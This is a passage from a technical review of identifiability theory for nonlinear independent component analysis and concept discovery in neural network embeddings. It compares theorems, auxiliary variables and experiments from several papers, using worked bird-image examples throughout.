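Hyvärinen and Morioka had already proposed linear ICA as a way to find the matrix A. The q(z_i) are independent within each segment and cannot be Gaussian, since q has an upper bound. But they may be dependent when the segments are pooled. In the precision example with equally long segments, z₁² averages 0.75, z₂² averages 0.70 and their product averages 0.45, so their covariance is −0.07. Linear ICA on the pooled features would therefore wrongly assume independence. One remedy is to apply it within a single segment, though this uses less data.

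Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, object that the pooled version requires a very large number of segments with randomly varying distributions. They avoid the step by fitting a complete model of the data, the identifiable variational autoencoder. Training now pushes the codes towards a distribution that depends on u, and the coordinates of the code are independent given u. The model allows noise in the observations and fewer sources than observed coordinates, which suits an embedding of 512 numbers that reflects a few dozen factors.

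The first theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues assumes that

- the mixing is one-to-one,
- the noise is of a kind that one can remove mathematically, as Gaussian noise is,
- each source has m differentiable, linearly independent statistics, and
- the matrix of differences is invertible for some mK + 1 values of u.

Any two models that fit the data perfectly then agree on the statistics of the sources, up to an invertible matrix and a constant. Two further theorems reduce the matrix to a reordering of the sources. The first applies when m is at least 2, the statistics are twice differentiable and the mixing has second-order cross derivatives, and the second when m = 1, the statistic both rises and falls, and the mixing has continuous partial derivatives.

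The statistic z² falls and then rises, so the last of these theorems covers the precision example. Suppose a rival model with zero-mean Gaussian sources y₁ and y₂ fits equally well. The first theorem then gives

z₁² = a y₁² + b y₂² + c.

The left side is smallest everywhere on the line z₁ = 0. If neither a nor b is zero, the right side is smallest at a single point or has no smallest value. A smooth one-to-one map cannot turn a line into a point, so a or b must be zero, and z₁ depends on only one rival source. The constant c is then zero, because both sides have zero as their smallest value. The rival source therefore equals z₁ times a constant, which may be negative. This is recovery up to permutation and scale. In general the theorem leaves a separate nonlinear function of each source undetermined, and we get the stricter result only because both models use zero-mean Gaussians.

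The table shows how many values of u the different theorems require.

| Theorem | Values of u needed | For 30 sources | What remains unknown besides constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning, one statistic | at least K + 1 | 31 | a matrix that mixes the statistics |
| Generalized contrastive learning, general case | 2K + 1 | 61 | the order and a function of each source |
| Generalized contrastive learning, m statistics | mK + 1 | 31 if m = 1, 61 if m = 2 | a matrix that mixes the statistics |
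| Identifiable variational autoencoder, with the extra conditions | mK + 1 | 31 if m = 1, 61 if m = 2 | the order and a function of each source |

Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the matrix cannot be removed in one important case. Suppose u is a class label that shifts the means of independent Gaussian sources while every variance stays at 1. In every class, the same rotation turns the sources into other independent Gaussians with variance 1 and different means, so the rotation cannot be identified however many classes there are. The statistic here is z itself, which is monotonically increasing, and the best available result is linear identifiability.

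They tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. They scored the results with the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each recovered coordinate with a source and averages the correlations. The identifiable model scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement estimated the sources poorly. The simulated sources were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment shows that training can find the solution when those assumptions hold.

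A second experiment revealed a weakness of time-contrastive learning. Khemakhem and colleagues gave one source a mean that changed strongly between segments and left that source unmixed in one observed coordinate. The classifier could then identify the segments from that coordinate alone, so it reached high accuracy without separating the sources. The identifiable autoencoder still recovered them. The theorem requires the exact log ratios, but a classifier can be accurate without computing them exactly. A network that classifies images well has therefore not necessarily separated the sources in its last layer.

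The published paper had extended the theory to discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof.

### Sources that depend on each other

None of these theorems requires the sources to be independent across the whole data set. Suppose half the birds belong to a large, white species and half to a small, dark one. Within each species, whiteness and wingspan vary independently, each with variance 1, but both means are 1 in the first species and −1 in the second. Across all the birds, the two sources have a correlation of 0.5. If u is the species, this correlation doesn't violate the theorems' assumptions, because it disappears within each species.

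Conditional independence fails if, within a species, white birds tend to be larger. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that it also usually fails when we compute u from the observation itself. If e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and we set u = e₁, then z₁ = u − z₂, so each source determines the other once u is fixed. An auxiliary variable has to add information that the embedding does not contain, because otherwise we could compute one for any data set and contradict the impossibility result.

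Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, relax conditional independence. The name stands for identifiable conditional energy-based deep models. They write the density of the sources as

p(z | u) = μ(z) · exp( Σ_i T_i(z_i) · λ_i(u) − Γ(u) ),

where T_i is the list of statistics of source i and Γ(u) again ensures that the density integrates to 1. In the earlier models μ(z) had to be a product of one factor per source. Now it can be any function and can therefore contain any dependence among the sources, provided that this part does not change with u. The influence of u must still act on each source separately.

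This works because subtracting the log density at one value of u from that at another removes log μ(z) along with the Jacobian term, so the dependence does not enter the equations for the statistics. The theorem still requires the condition on the matrix of differences. It also requires that each source have at least two statistics, or that every source have a single non-monotonic one. It then guarantees recovery of the sources up to their order and a separate function of each.

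The precision example extends to this case. For correlated Gaussians, the precisions become the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. If the off-diagonal entry is 1 in all three segments and the diagonals are (2, 2), (5, 2) and (2, 10), the sources have correlations of −0.50, −0.32 and −0.22, so they are dependent in every segment. The diagonal entries that change from the first segment again differ by 3 and 8, and the theorem applies. It would not apply if the off-diagonal entry also changed, because the log ratios would then contain the product z₁z₂.

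Khemakhem and colleagues simulated five sources of this kind. Their method recovered them better than time-contrastive learning and the identifiable autoencoder did, particularly when the mixing network had four layers. This is to be expected, because the other two methods assume a conditional independence that the data lacked.

They also proved a result that assumes nothing about how the data arose. Their model builds the density of an image given u from the dot product of two lists of features, one computed from the image and one from u. Under mild conditions, two such models that fit the same data have the same image features up to a linear map. If the features cannot be negative, or if their squares are added as further features, they match up to order, scale and a constant shift. They trained the model from 20 random starting points on each of three collections of small images, and the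 learned features matched more closely across runs than those of models without u. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, the theorem establishes statistical rather than structural identifiability.

### How much data is enough?

All these guarantees assume unlimited data and a perfectly trained model. With finite data, the log ratios contain errors, which matter more the closer the differences are to being proportional. With precisions (1, 1), (4, 4.1) and (9, 8.9), the matrix of differences is invertible, but an error of 0.1 in the first log ratio shifts the estimate of z₁² by about 1.4, compared with 0.07 in the original example. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues note that randomly chosen parameters satisfy the variability condition with probability one, but this doesn't guarantee that the differences are far enough from proportional to give accurate estimates from finite data.

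Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a formula for the number of samples that generalized contrastive learning needs. Let ε be 1 minus the mean correlation coefficient and δ the permitted probability of failure. The required number of samples n is then proportional to

(K + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Δ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable u changes the sources. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the source distributions at any two values of u. By the formula, the amount of data needed roughly doubles when the number of sources doubles, quadruples when the target error is halved, and halves when Δ doubles. Jiang derives upper and lower bounds of this form. The upper bound applies to the encoder with the lowest possible training loss, and extending it to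 ordinary gradient training requires a further assumption about the shape of the loss.

However, Δ is a poor substitute for the variability condition. It is about 0.32 for the precisions (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 9), and about 0.26 for (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9). The formula therefore predicts similar sample sizes for the two cases, although no amount of data can determine the rotation in the second. A method could return the sources rotated by 45 degrees and have an error of 0.29 however large the sample. Jiang assumes that a positive Δ makes the loss rise in every direction away from the true solution, but in the second case the loss stays flat along the rotation. A correct bound would have to depend on how far the matrix of differences is from losing rank.

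The simulations mixed artificial sources with a small neural network. With Δ = 1, Jiang reports needing 5,000 samples for 10 sources and 25,000 for 50 to reach an error of 0.10, with the number rising linearly in between. For 20 sources, the requirement fell from 25,000 samples at Δ = 0.5 to 2,500 at Δ = 5. Both patterns match the formula almost perfectly.

The error should have fallen in proportion to n^(−0.5) as the sample size n grew from 500 to 10,000. In the best of the 15 training configurations Jiang tried, it fell in proportion to n^(−0.0014), which is practically no change. The results also conflict with one another. Another experiment used 10 sources, Δ = 1 and 5,000 samples, the setting that supposedly gives an error of 0.10, but the errors were between 0.53 and 0.65 and generally higher after longer training.

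Jiang blames imperfect optimisation and points to a test in which training started near the true solution. In that test, the error fell from 0.58 to only 0.51 as the data grew twentyfold, whereas the formula predicts about 0.13. Another possible explanation is that the sources were not identifiable, since the experiment used five values of u for ten sources and every recovery theorem above needs at least eleven. In that case, neither more data nor better training would have helped.

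Jiang's rule of thumb is that an error of 0.10 requires about 500K/Δ samples. For K = 30 sources and Δ = 1, that would be 15,000 images, slightly more than the bird data set contains. But the rule is not a reliable guide, because the results are so contradictory.

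## What can serve as the auxiliary variable when nobody has labelled the concepts?

Applying these theorems to a trained network requires an auxiliary variable u for each image. Even if nobody has recorded the birds' wingspan or plumage colour, the images may come with a species name, a position in a video or a second picture of the same bird. Any of these can serve as u if it meets the conditional independence and variability requirements. Several candidates also have their own theorems, which replace these two requirements with others.

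### Class labels and image domains

The bird photographs are labelled with 200 species, more than the 61 values of u that the general theorem requires for 30 sources. But one would have to learn how the 30 sources vary from only about 59 photographs per species.

A more basic difficulty is that a class label may leave the sources dependent within each class. In some bird species, males are whiter and have longer wingspans than females. Suppose being male adds 0.5 to both whiteness and wingspan, being female subtracts 0.5 from both, and the two sources are otherwise independent with variance 1. If half the birds are male, the sources have a correlation of 0.2 within the species, because sex affects both and the species label does not record it.

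Such dependence can lead a method to the wrong answer. Suppose that in every species whiteness and wingspan are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Their means and shared variance differ between species. The sum z₁ + z₂ and the difference z₂ − z₁ are then uncorrelated, and therefore independent, in every species. A method that looks for independence given the species will return these two mixtures instead of the true sources, and more photographs will only make this error more consistent. ICE-BeeM tolerates some dependence, but only if the dependent part of the density is the same in every class, and here it changes with the variance.

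Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use class labels differently. They rely on the pattern of which classes have any effect on which sources. In their model, an image can belong to several classes. The table shows one of their examples, where 1 means the class affects the source.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
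| Source 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Their condition, structural diversity, requires that every source have at least one class that affects it and a set of classes that don't affect it but together affect all the other sources. All three sources here meet the condition because class 1 affects only sources 1 and 3, class 3 only sources 2 and 3, and class 4 only sources 1 and 2. If the fitted model also uses no more links between classes and sources than the true one, and some technical conditions hold, one can recover every source that depends on the classes, up to order and a separate function of each. Four classes are enough for the three sources here, whereas the general theorem would need seven. When only some sources meet the condition, comparing two classes still separates the sources that only the first class affects from all the sources that the second affects.

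Zheng and colleagues say this fails for dog breeds, because overlapping features such as "barks" and "furry" do not distinguish one breed from another. It also fails for wingspan and plumage colour, which vary with the species but are present in every bird, so the table would contain only ones. The theorem suits features that some classes lack, such as a turtle's shell. It still assumes independence within a class, which Zheng and colleagues defend with the example of wings and feathers, which are related but become independent given the class "bird".

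In their simulations, the recovered sources correlated more closely with the true ones when the data satisfied the condition than when the data violated it. They also trained models on five collections of real images and showed how pictures change as one recovered coordinate varies. For pullovers, three coordinates appeared to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. The pictures make this interpretation plausible but do not test it, because nobody knows the true sources of these images.

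An analyst can also use whole collections of images instead of a label on each one. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, start from an unfiltered base collection and add others that someone has filtered for particular concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. The filter is imprecise. If c is the true value of the concept in an image and b the value the filter aims at, the image enters the collection with a probability proportional to exp(−(b − c)²/2σ²). The log ratio between the filtered and the base density is then, up to a constant,

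bc/σ² − c²/2σ².

For a filter centred at whiteness 1 with σ = 0.5, this is 4c − 2c², which is largest at c = 1. The density of the base collection cancels, so whiteness and wingspan can depend on each other in any way.

Rajendran and colleagues typically need n + 1 filtered collections and the base collection to recover n concepts. For 30 concepts, that is 32 collections, whereas adapting the proof for the identifiable variational autoencoder would require 61. For any two concepts, some collection must filter for the first and not the second. The theorem then gives the value of each concept up to order, scale and a constant shift, however many other factors influence the images.

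They tested this on simulated data with nonlinear mixing. The mean correlation coefficient was 0.96 for two concepts among three latent dimensions and 0.87 for four concepts among eight. In both cases, a linear map from the recovered values explained 94 per cent of the variance in the true values, so the lower score for four concepts probably comes more from mixing among the recovered concepts than from lost information.

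The analyst need not know which concepts each collection was filtered for, but somebody must have done the filtering. Search results for "white bird" are already filtered, but they probably also favour swans and open water. If so, the filter acts on several sources at once in a way that the formula does not describe.

Image domain, such as photograph or sketch, is a poor choice for u. The theorems require the same mixing for every value of u, but a photograph and a sketch of the same bird have very different pixels. Treating the medium as another source would violate the requirement that sources have a smooth density within each domain, because the medium takes only one value there. The region where a photograph was taken is a better candidate if the cameras are similar, because the birds and backgrounds differ between regions while the way they produce pixels stays the same.

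### Labels computed from the image

Labels made by clustering the embeddings or by taking the network's predicted class can fail in the same way as the earlier choice u = e₁, because they are deterministic functions of the embedding.

Suppose that whiteness (z₁) and wingspan (z₂) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that a clustering algorithm divides the birds at the line z₁ + z₂ = 1. In the lower cluster a very white bird must have short wings, so clustering has given two independent sources a correlation of −0.5 within that cluster.

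Splitting the birds at z₁ = 0.5 would keep the sources independent within both groups, but we can only do this if we already know the direction for whiteness. Someone who took the scrambled outputs y₁ and y₂ from the earlier rotation example for the sources could instead split the birds at y₁ = 0.5, and would find y₁ and y₂ independent within both groups. Either pair can produce a label that agrees with it, so such a label is not evidence for either pair.

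An expert can also identify the species from a photograph, so the species name is very nearly a function of the image. It differs from a cluster number in how it arose. A bird's species influences its size and plumage, so fixing the species removes the dependence it caused between them. Suppose instead that annotators label birds "conspicuous" if they are large or white. A small bird with this label must be white, so fixing the label makes size and colour dependent even if they were independent before.

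Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, demonstrate this effect with simulated images of a water container. The height of the water and the hole in the container determine how the water flows out. When they used every observable source, including the flow, as the auxiliary variable, the water height and the hole became dependent and the learned representation entangled them. Disentanglement was better when they used only the size of a ball in the water. To choose the variable, they relied on a known causal graph of the sources, which an analyst of unlabelled photographs does not have.

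They identify a second difficulty with measuring a source from the image and using it as u. Suppose a detector measures the angle of a robot arm, and the analyst wants to recover the remaining sources given that angle. The angle affects the pixels directly, so the function from the remaining sources to the image changes with the angle. The Jacobian terms in the log ratios then no longer cancel, so the standard proof fails. Kim and colleagues repair the proof by assuming that the mixing preserves volume, which they acknowledge is quite strict. Even then, they recover only groups of sources, and the sources within a group can remain mixed.

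### Neighbouring video frames

In a video, the embedding of the previous frame can serve as u. It tells us something about the current sources that the current embedding does not, namely where they were a moment ago. Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed in 2017, trains a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from pairs whose members come from random times. If the sources are independent of one another as whole time series, the Jacobian terms cancel and the ideal log odds are a sum with one term per source:

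log p(z_{i,t}, z_{i,t−1}) − log p(z_{i,t}) − log p(z_{i,t−1}).

The theorem places two conditions on the cross-derivative of this term, which is its derivative with respect to both the present and the past value. The cross-derivative must not be zero throughout any region, since the past would then carry no information there. It also must not be a constant times a function of the present value times the same function of the past value. Under these conditions, one can recover the sources up to their order and a separate function applied to each.

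The second condition excludes Gaussian processes. If a Gaussian source has variance 1 and a correlation of ρ between frames, the cross-derivative is the constant ρ/(1 − ρ²), which splits trivially. If two such sources have the same correlation as each other at every time lag, rotating them does not change the distribution of the video. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, believe the original version of this condition was slightly too weak to prove the theorem, and they use a stricter one.

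The method has done poorly in at least one recent comparison. Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, mixed three speech recordings with a nonlinear function and compared several ways of separating them. Permutation-contrastive learning scored no better than the untreated mixtures. At the strongest mixing, Liu's own method reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.93, and a linear method based on correlations over time reached 0.85 to 0.88.

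Natural video has a further regularity that a method can exploit. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between video frames. Most changes were small and a few were large. They model the change Δᵢ in each source with a density proportional to

exp(−λ|Δᵢ|^α),

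where α = 2 gives a Gaussian and smaller values give more very small and very large changes. The best fit to the videos was α ≈ 0.5.

A step of length 1 along one source shows how this excludes rotations. After a 45-degree rotation, the same step changes both coordinates by about 0.71. The table shows the sum of |Δᵢ|^α over the two coordinates, where a higher sum means a less probable step.

| α | Step along one source | Same step after the rotation |
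|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 |

The two descriptions are equally probable if the changes are Gaussian, but when α is below 2, the rotated model assigns the wrong probabilities to the observed pairs of frames. The theorem also rules out nonlinear scrambling of the sources. It assumes that each source is standard Gaussian at any one moment and that all changes follow the density above with the same λ and α. A map that preserves both must preserve lengths and distances between the sources, and for α < 2 only reordering the sources and changing their signs does this.

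The guarantee is therefore stronger than that of permutation-contrastive learning, but it requires stronger assumptions. The earlier theorem does not cover changes with α = 1, because their cross-derivative is zero wherever the source has moved. Klindt and colleagues built the density with α = 1 into a variational autoencoder, which often did better than earlier methods on benchmarks with known factors. Their measurements conflict with their assumption that sources change independently. For example, an object's position and apparent size change together when it moves towards the camera.

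Video also can't separate the traits in the bird example, because a bird's wingspan and plumage stay the same throughout a clip. Any mixture of the two, such as their sum, stays the same too, so comparing frames of one bird can't distinguish the true traits from mixtures of them. Neighbouring frames can separate position from pose, but fixed traits need another auxiliary variable.

### Pairs of images and second views

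Image pairs that differ in only a few sources would solve this problem if one could obtain them. Locatello and colleagues proved identifiability for such pairs in 2020. In the experimental set-up, as Klindt and colleagues describe it, the two images in a pair differ in k sources, with k drawn at random between 1 and one less than the total, so at least one source always stays the same.

The rotation example shows why this is informative. Two pictures show birds with the same wingspan, 0.5, but whiteness 0.5 and 0.9. The true sources go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5), so only one changes. Both scrambled outputs change, from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.82, 0.82). If we know that the pictures differ in only one source, we can reject the scrambled model.

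Klindt and colleagues object that one has to know how many sources differ, which one cannot tell from natural video. Suitable pairs of bird photographs are hard to find because two birds seldom differ only in colour. Rendering software can produce such pairs, but only for factors that its users already control, and labels for those factors would be easy to get.

A second view of the same scene is easier to find. It may be another photograph of the same bird or a recording from a different kind of sensor. Gresele and colleagues consider two observations

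x₁ = f₁(z) and x₂ = f₂(g(z, n)),

where f₁ and f₂ are different unknown mixings and g adds separate random noise n to each source. A network learns to distinguish matching pairs of views from mismatched ones. If the views are "sufficiently distinct", one can recover the sources from x₁ up to order and a separate function of each. If both views are noisy, one recovers each source together with its own noise. With an unlimited number of views, the noise can also be removed under certain conditions.

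The noise is necessary for the proof, which rules out using a second network's embedding of the same photograph as the second view. The auxiliary variable u would again be a deterministic function of the image. If both networks preserve all the sources, u also determines the sources exactly, so they cannot vary once u is fixed.

Not every kind of noise is suitable. The condition for distinct views resembles the variability condition, since it requires 2K linearly independent vectors of first and second derivatives for K sources. If the noise is additive and Gaussian with constant variance, the second derivatives are constant and the vectors span only K + 1 dimensions, which is too few for two or more sources. The theorem also assumes that the sources are independent across the whole data set. Noisy measurements of a bird's whiteness and wingspan do not remove a correlation between the two,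 so in this respect a second view is a weaker auxiliary variable than a good class label.

### Augmentations

An analyst can also make the second image, for example by changing the brightness of a photograph or cropping it. Such augmentations take almost no effort and work with any fixed encoder. They are useful because the analyst knows that they leave certain sources unchanged, such as the length of a bird's wings when the photograph is brightened. A second version alone does not provide this knowledge, since adding random noise to an embedding would also produce one.

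von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turn this into a theorem. They divide the sources into content, which the augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. Under their conditions, pairs of original and augmented images identify the content block up to an invertible mapping. To study the augmentations that people use in practice, they created Causal3DIdent, a collection of complex images whose sources depend on one another causally.

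Recovering a block does not guarantee recovering the individual concepts in it. Suppose the augmentation changes only brightness, so that whiteness and wingspan are content. The theorem guarantees two numbers that together contain all the information about whiteness and wingspan and none about brightness. The scrambled outputs y₁ and y₂ meet this condition, just as the true sources do.

The same conclusion holds if u is the augmented image. This image determines the content exactly, so the content has no density given u and the variability condition cannot apply to it. If the augmentation replaces the brightness with an unrelated random value, u contains no information about the original brightness.

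An augmentation that changed everything except wingspan would leave a block with wingspan as its only source. But designing it would require knowing how wingspan appears in an image, which is most of what concept discovery is supposed to find out. Augmentations also depend on a correct division into content and style. Shifting the colours of a photograph changes the apparent plumage, so plumage colour then counts as style. And if training has already made the encoder invariant to brightness, changing the brightness will not change the embedding.

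### Context within one image

The remaining candidate is another part of the same image. If each part has its own embedding, this avoids the mistake of computing u from the embedding. For example, the patch to the left of a given patch carries information about that patch's sources, since textures and colours tend to continue, but it is not a function of that patch.

The 2021 theorem of Hälvä and colleagues covers this case, because the index t that stands for time in a video can also be a position on a two-dimensional grid. Each source is now a field with one value per position, and the same mixing applies everywhere:

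e_t = h(z_t) + noise.

The noise may have any distribution, even an unknown one, if the signal meets some conditions on its tails and shape. The fields must be independent of one another, and each field's values at two positions must depend on each other in the way permutation-contrastive learning requires. The theorem shows that the sources can then be recovered up to their order and a separate function of each.

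Here the auxiliary variable is the content of the neighbouring patches. Their coordinates alone would be far less useful, because they fail the variability condition when a texture has the same distribution all over the image.

*Identifiable Feature Learning for Spatial Data with Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, So and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first algorithm for spatial data. It models each source as a t-process, which is like a Gaussian process but produces extreme values more often, and proves that such sources are identifiable under the conditions of the 2021 theorem. Gaussian fields are identifiable only if each has a different covariance kernel, the function that describes how correlation falls with distance. Suppose two Gaussian fields have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between neighbouring patches. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first output in one patch has a covariance of −0.2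 with the second output in the next. Independent sources would have a covariance of zero, so the rotation can be detected. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero even after the rotation.

Hälvä and colleagues simulated 6 or 12 sources on a 32-by-32 grid. When the kernels differed, both versions of the method clearly outperformed linear ICA and an identifiable variational autoencoder that used the coordinates as u. When all the kernels were the same, the t-process version had a mean correlation coefficient 0.05 to 0.15 higher than the Gaussian one, as the theory predicts. But the Gaussian version did not fail completely, and the gap closed as the mixing became more nonlinear. The researchers suggest that their specific kernel and network restricted the solutions more than the theorem assumes.

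They also applied the method to satellite images of more than 4,000 crop fields in Kenya, each photographed at six dates. A classifier identified the date correctly 58 per cent of the time with the t-process features and 27 per cent with the raw images, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The features evidently capture something about how crops grow, but this test does not show whether each feature corresponds to one true source.

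Liu's method uses spatial context more directly. It gives each source its own auxiliary variable, the values of that source at other positions. Given these values, the other sources should not help predict the source's value at the current position. Liu proves that this identifies the sources, up to order and a separate function of each, if they depend on their contexts in sufficiently different ways. In one experiment, Liu overlaid two handwritten digits by mixing their brightness nonlinearly at each pixel, then separated them using the surrounding 5-by-5-pixel patch as context. With mild mixing, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.99, but the untreated mixture already scored 0.97. Liu's experiments used at most three sources.

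In the digit example, a source is the brightness of one digit at one pixel, so "being a seven" is not a source. In a photograph, local colour or texture could be a source, but wingspan could not, because it has no value at a single patch. The theorems also assume that the embedding at a position depends only on the sources at that position. Many networks keep a separate list of numbers for each patch in their intermediate layers, but these lists usually reflect a wider area of the image. Once the network has reduced the photograph to a single list of 512 numbers, there are no neighbouring positions left to compare.

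One way around this is to cut each photograph into regions and pass every region through the encoder separately. Morioka and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, provide a theorem for data that divide into such groups. Each group m has its own sources and its own invertible mixing, so that its embedding is e^m = h^m(z^m). Within a group the sources may depend on one another in any way. Between groups, the log density contains a term

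λ_ab φ(z_a, z_b)

for each pair of sources, where φ is the same function throughout and λ_ab is the strength of the link from source a to source b.

The other regions now serve as u. Every source must be linked to at least one source in another region, and the patterns of links must be linearly independent. Linear independence would fail if beak colour and eye colour in one region had equally strong links to the same sources elsewhere. The function φ must also be asymmetric and sufficiently complex, which excludes linear Gaussian relations. One can then recover the sources in each region up to their order and a separate function applied to each, even if they are correlated. Morioka and Hyvärinen report better results than existing methods on artificial data, on images and on simulated gene networks.

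Photographs are hard to divide into groups that satisfy the theorem. It requires each source to affect only one region, but a bird's plumage colour shows wherever the bird does. One could treat the colours in the left and right halves as two sources, but they would be almost identical, and the theorem requires a density in which each can vary while the other stays fixed. Wingspan cannot be divided this way because neither half of the picture contains it. Grouping therefore replaces the assumption of independence with an assumption about which pixels each source can affect.

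## Does training already reduce the mixing to a linear one?

Leemann and colleagues trained their bird network to identify the species in each photograph, and the species label may already have acted as an auxiliary variable during training. In time-contrastive learning, a network trained to tell time segments apart learns features that are weighted sums of simple functions of the sources. Telling species apart is the same kind of problem, with species in place of segments. If the parallel holds, the trained network's embedding is e = Dz for some unknown matrix D, and concept discovery only has to undo a linear mixing.

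The parallel rests on how classifiers compute probabilities. The last layer of almost every image classifier gives class c the score w_c · e + b_c, where the weights w_c and the constant b_c belong to that class. The network turns these scores into probabilities in such a way that

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (w_a − w_b) · e + b_a − b_b

for any two classes a and b. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct class. With unlimited data and perfect training, the left-hand side equals the true log odds of the two classes given the image, so the data determine how the embedding varies along each difference w_a − w_b.

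### Networks that agree with each other

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this equation to compare two networks that assign the same probabilities to every image. Leaving out the constants, their embeddings e and e′ satisfy

(w′_a − w′_b) · e′ = (w_a − w_b) · e

for every pair of classes. Suppose the embeddings have m coordinates and one can find m pairs of classes whose weight differences are linearly independent in both networks. Solving the m equations then gives e′ = Ae for an invertible matrix A. This takes at least m + 1 classes, or 513 for an embedding of 512 numbers, so the 200 bird species are too few.

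In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, networks with different random starting points learned embeddings that matched almost perfectly, up to a linear map, after about 4,000 training steps. Roeder and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on small photographs to match the upper part of each image to its lower part. The linear similarity between the networks rose with the amount of data and the size of the networks. When they compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the features just before the final linear layer were more linearly related across models than those from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the layer directly before the final linear one, so someone looking for concepts in an earlier layer cannot rely on it.

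The agreement is between networks and need not extend to the true sources. Suppose three equally common bird species have independent Gaussian sources with these means and variances:

| Species | Whiteness z₁ | Wingspan z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| B | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| C | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0.25, variance 1 |

The log odds of B against A are z₁ − 0.5, and those of C against A are (z₂ + z₁²)/4 − 0.38. Every perfect classifier with a two-dimensional embedding must therefore store weighted sums of z₁ and z₂ + z₁², apart from constants. All such networks agree up to a linear map, and in all of them wingspan appears only in a sum with the square of whiteness. This is the same nonlinear encoder from which no matrix M could recover wingspan. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, Roeder and colleagues' result is statistical identifiability.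 Structural identifiability requires an assumption about how the classes relate to the sources.

### Classes as clusters on a sphere

In the example, the embedding is not linear in the sources because whiteness varies more within species C than within the other species, which adds a squared whiteness term to the log odds. If the log odds between classes were linear in the sources, the embedding would be too.

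In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues obtained a linear result of this kind for contrastive learning, in which a network sees an image and has to pick out its partner, such as an augmented version, from among other images. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) explain that the result assumes the images' sources are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, and the partner's sources cluster around those of the original image equally in all directions. Under these assumptions, optimal training recovers the sources up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues point out that real images probably form clusters rather than spreading evenly, and that practitioners often discard the last few layers of the network after training, so the guarantee covers features they don't use.

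Their own theorem addresses both points. They start from instance discrimination, where every training image has its own label, augmented versions of the image share this label, and the network learns to predict it. They then extend the result to ordinary classification. In their model each class c has a unit vector v_c, and the sources of its images follow the density

p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · z)

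on the unit sphere. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere, and a larger κ makes the clusters tighter. The image generator g must be continuous and one-to-one, and the labels must be equally common. Setting the network's log odds equal to the true ones gives

(w_a − w_b) · h(z) = κ (v_a − v_b) · z.

If the differences v_a − v_b span all K dimensions, one can solve for h(z), and the solution is linear. The theorem therefore needs at least K + 1 class vectors that do not all lie in one hyperplane.

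For example, if two sources z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and three classes are centred at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the log odds of the second and third classes relative to the first are κ(z₂ − z₁) and −2κz₁. Together these determine both sources. With only the classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the log odds depend on z₁ alone, so the network can store z₂ in any form or omit it.

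Giving every image its own label does not get around this requirement. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two images from the same class get the same weight vector w. If the 11,788 bird photographs came from 200 such classes, 11,788 separate labels would fix no more dimensions than the 200 species names.

The result recovers the sources only up to a linear map because the classes differ only in where their clusters lie, as in Khemakhem and colleagues' example with shifted means. The assumption that the sources lie on a unit sphere is stranger, because it prevents them from varying freely. If whiteness has its largest value, 1, every other source must be zero. Reizinger and colleagues mention the pose of an object as a factor whose geometry does not fit their model.

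### What the experiments measure

In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 samples and measured how much of the variance in the sources a linear map from the embedding could explain.

| Sources | Classes | Distribution within a class | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
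| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |

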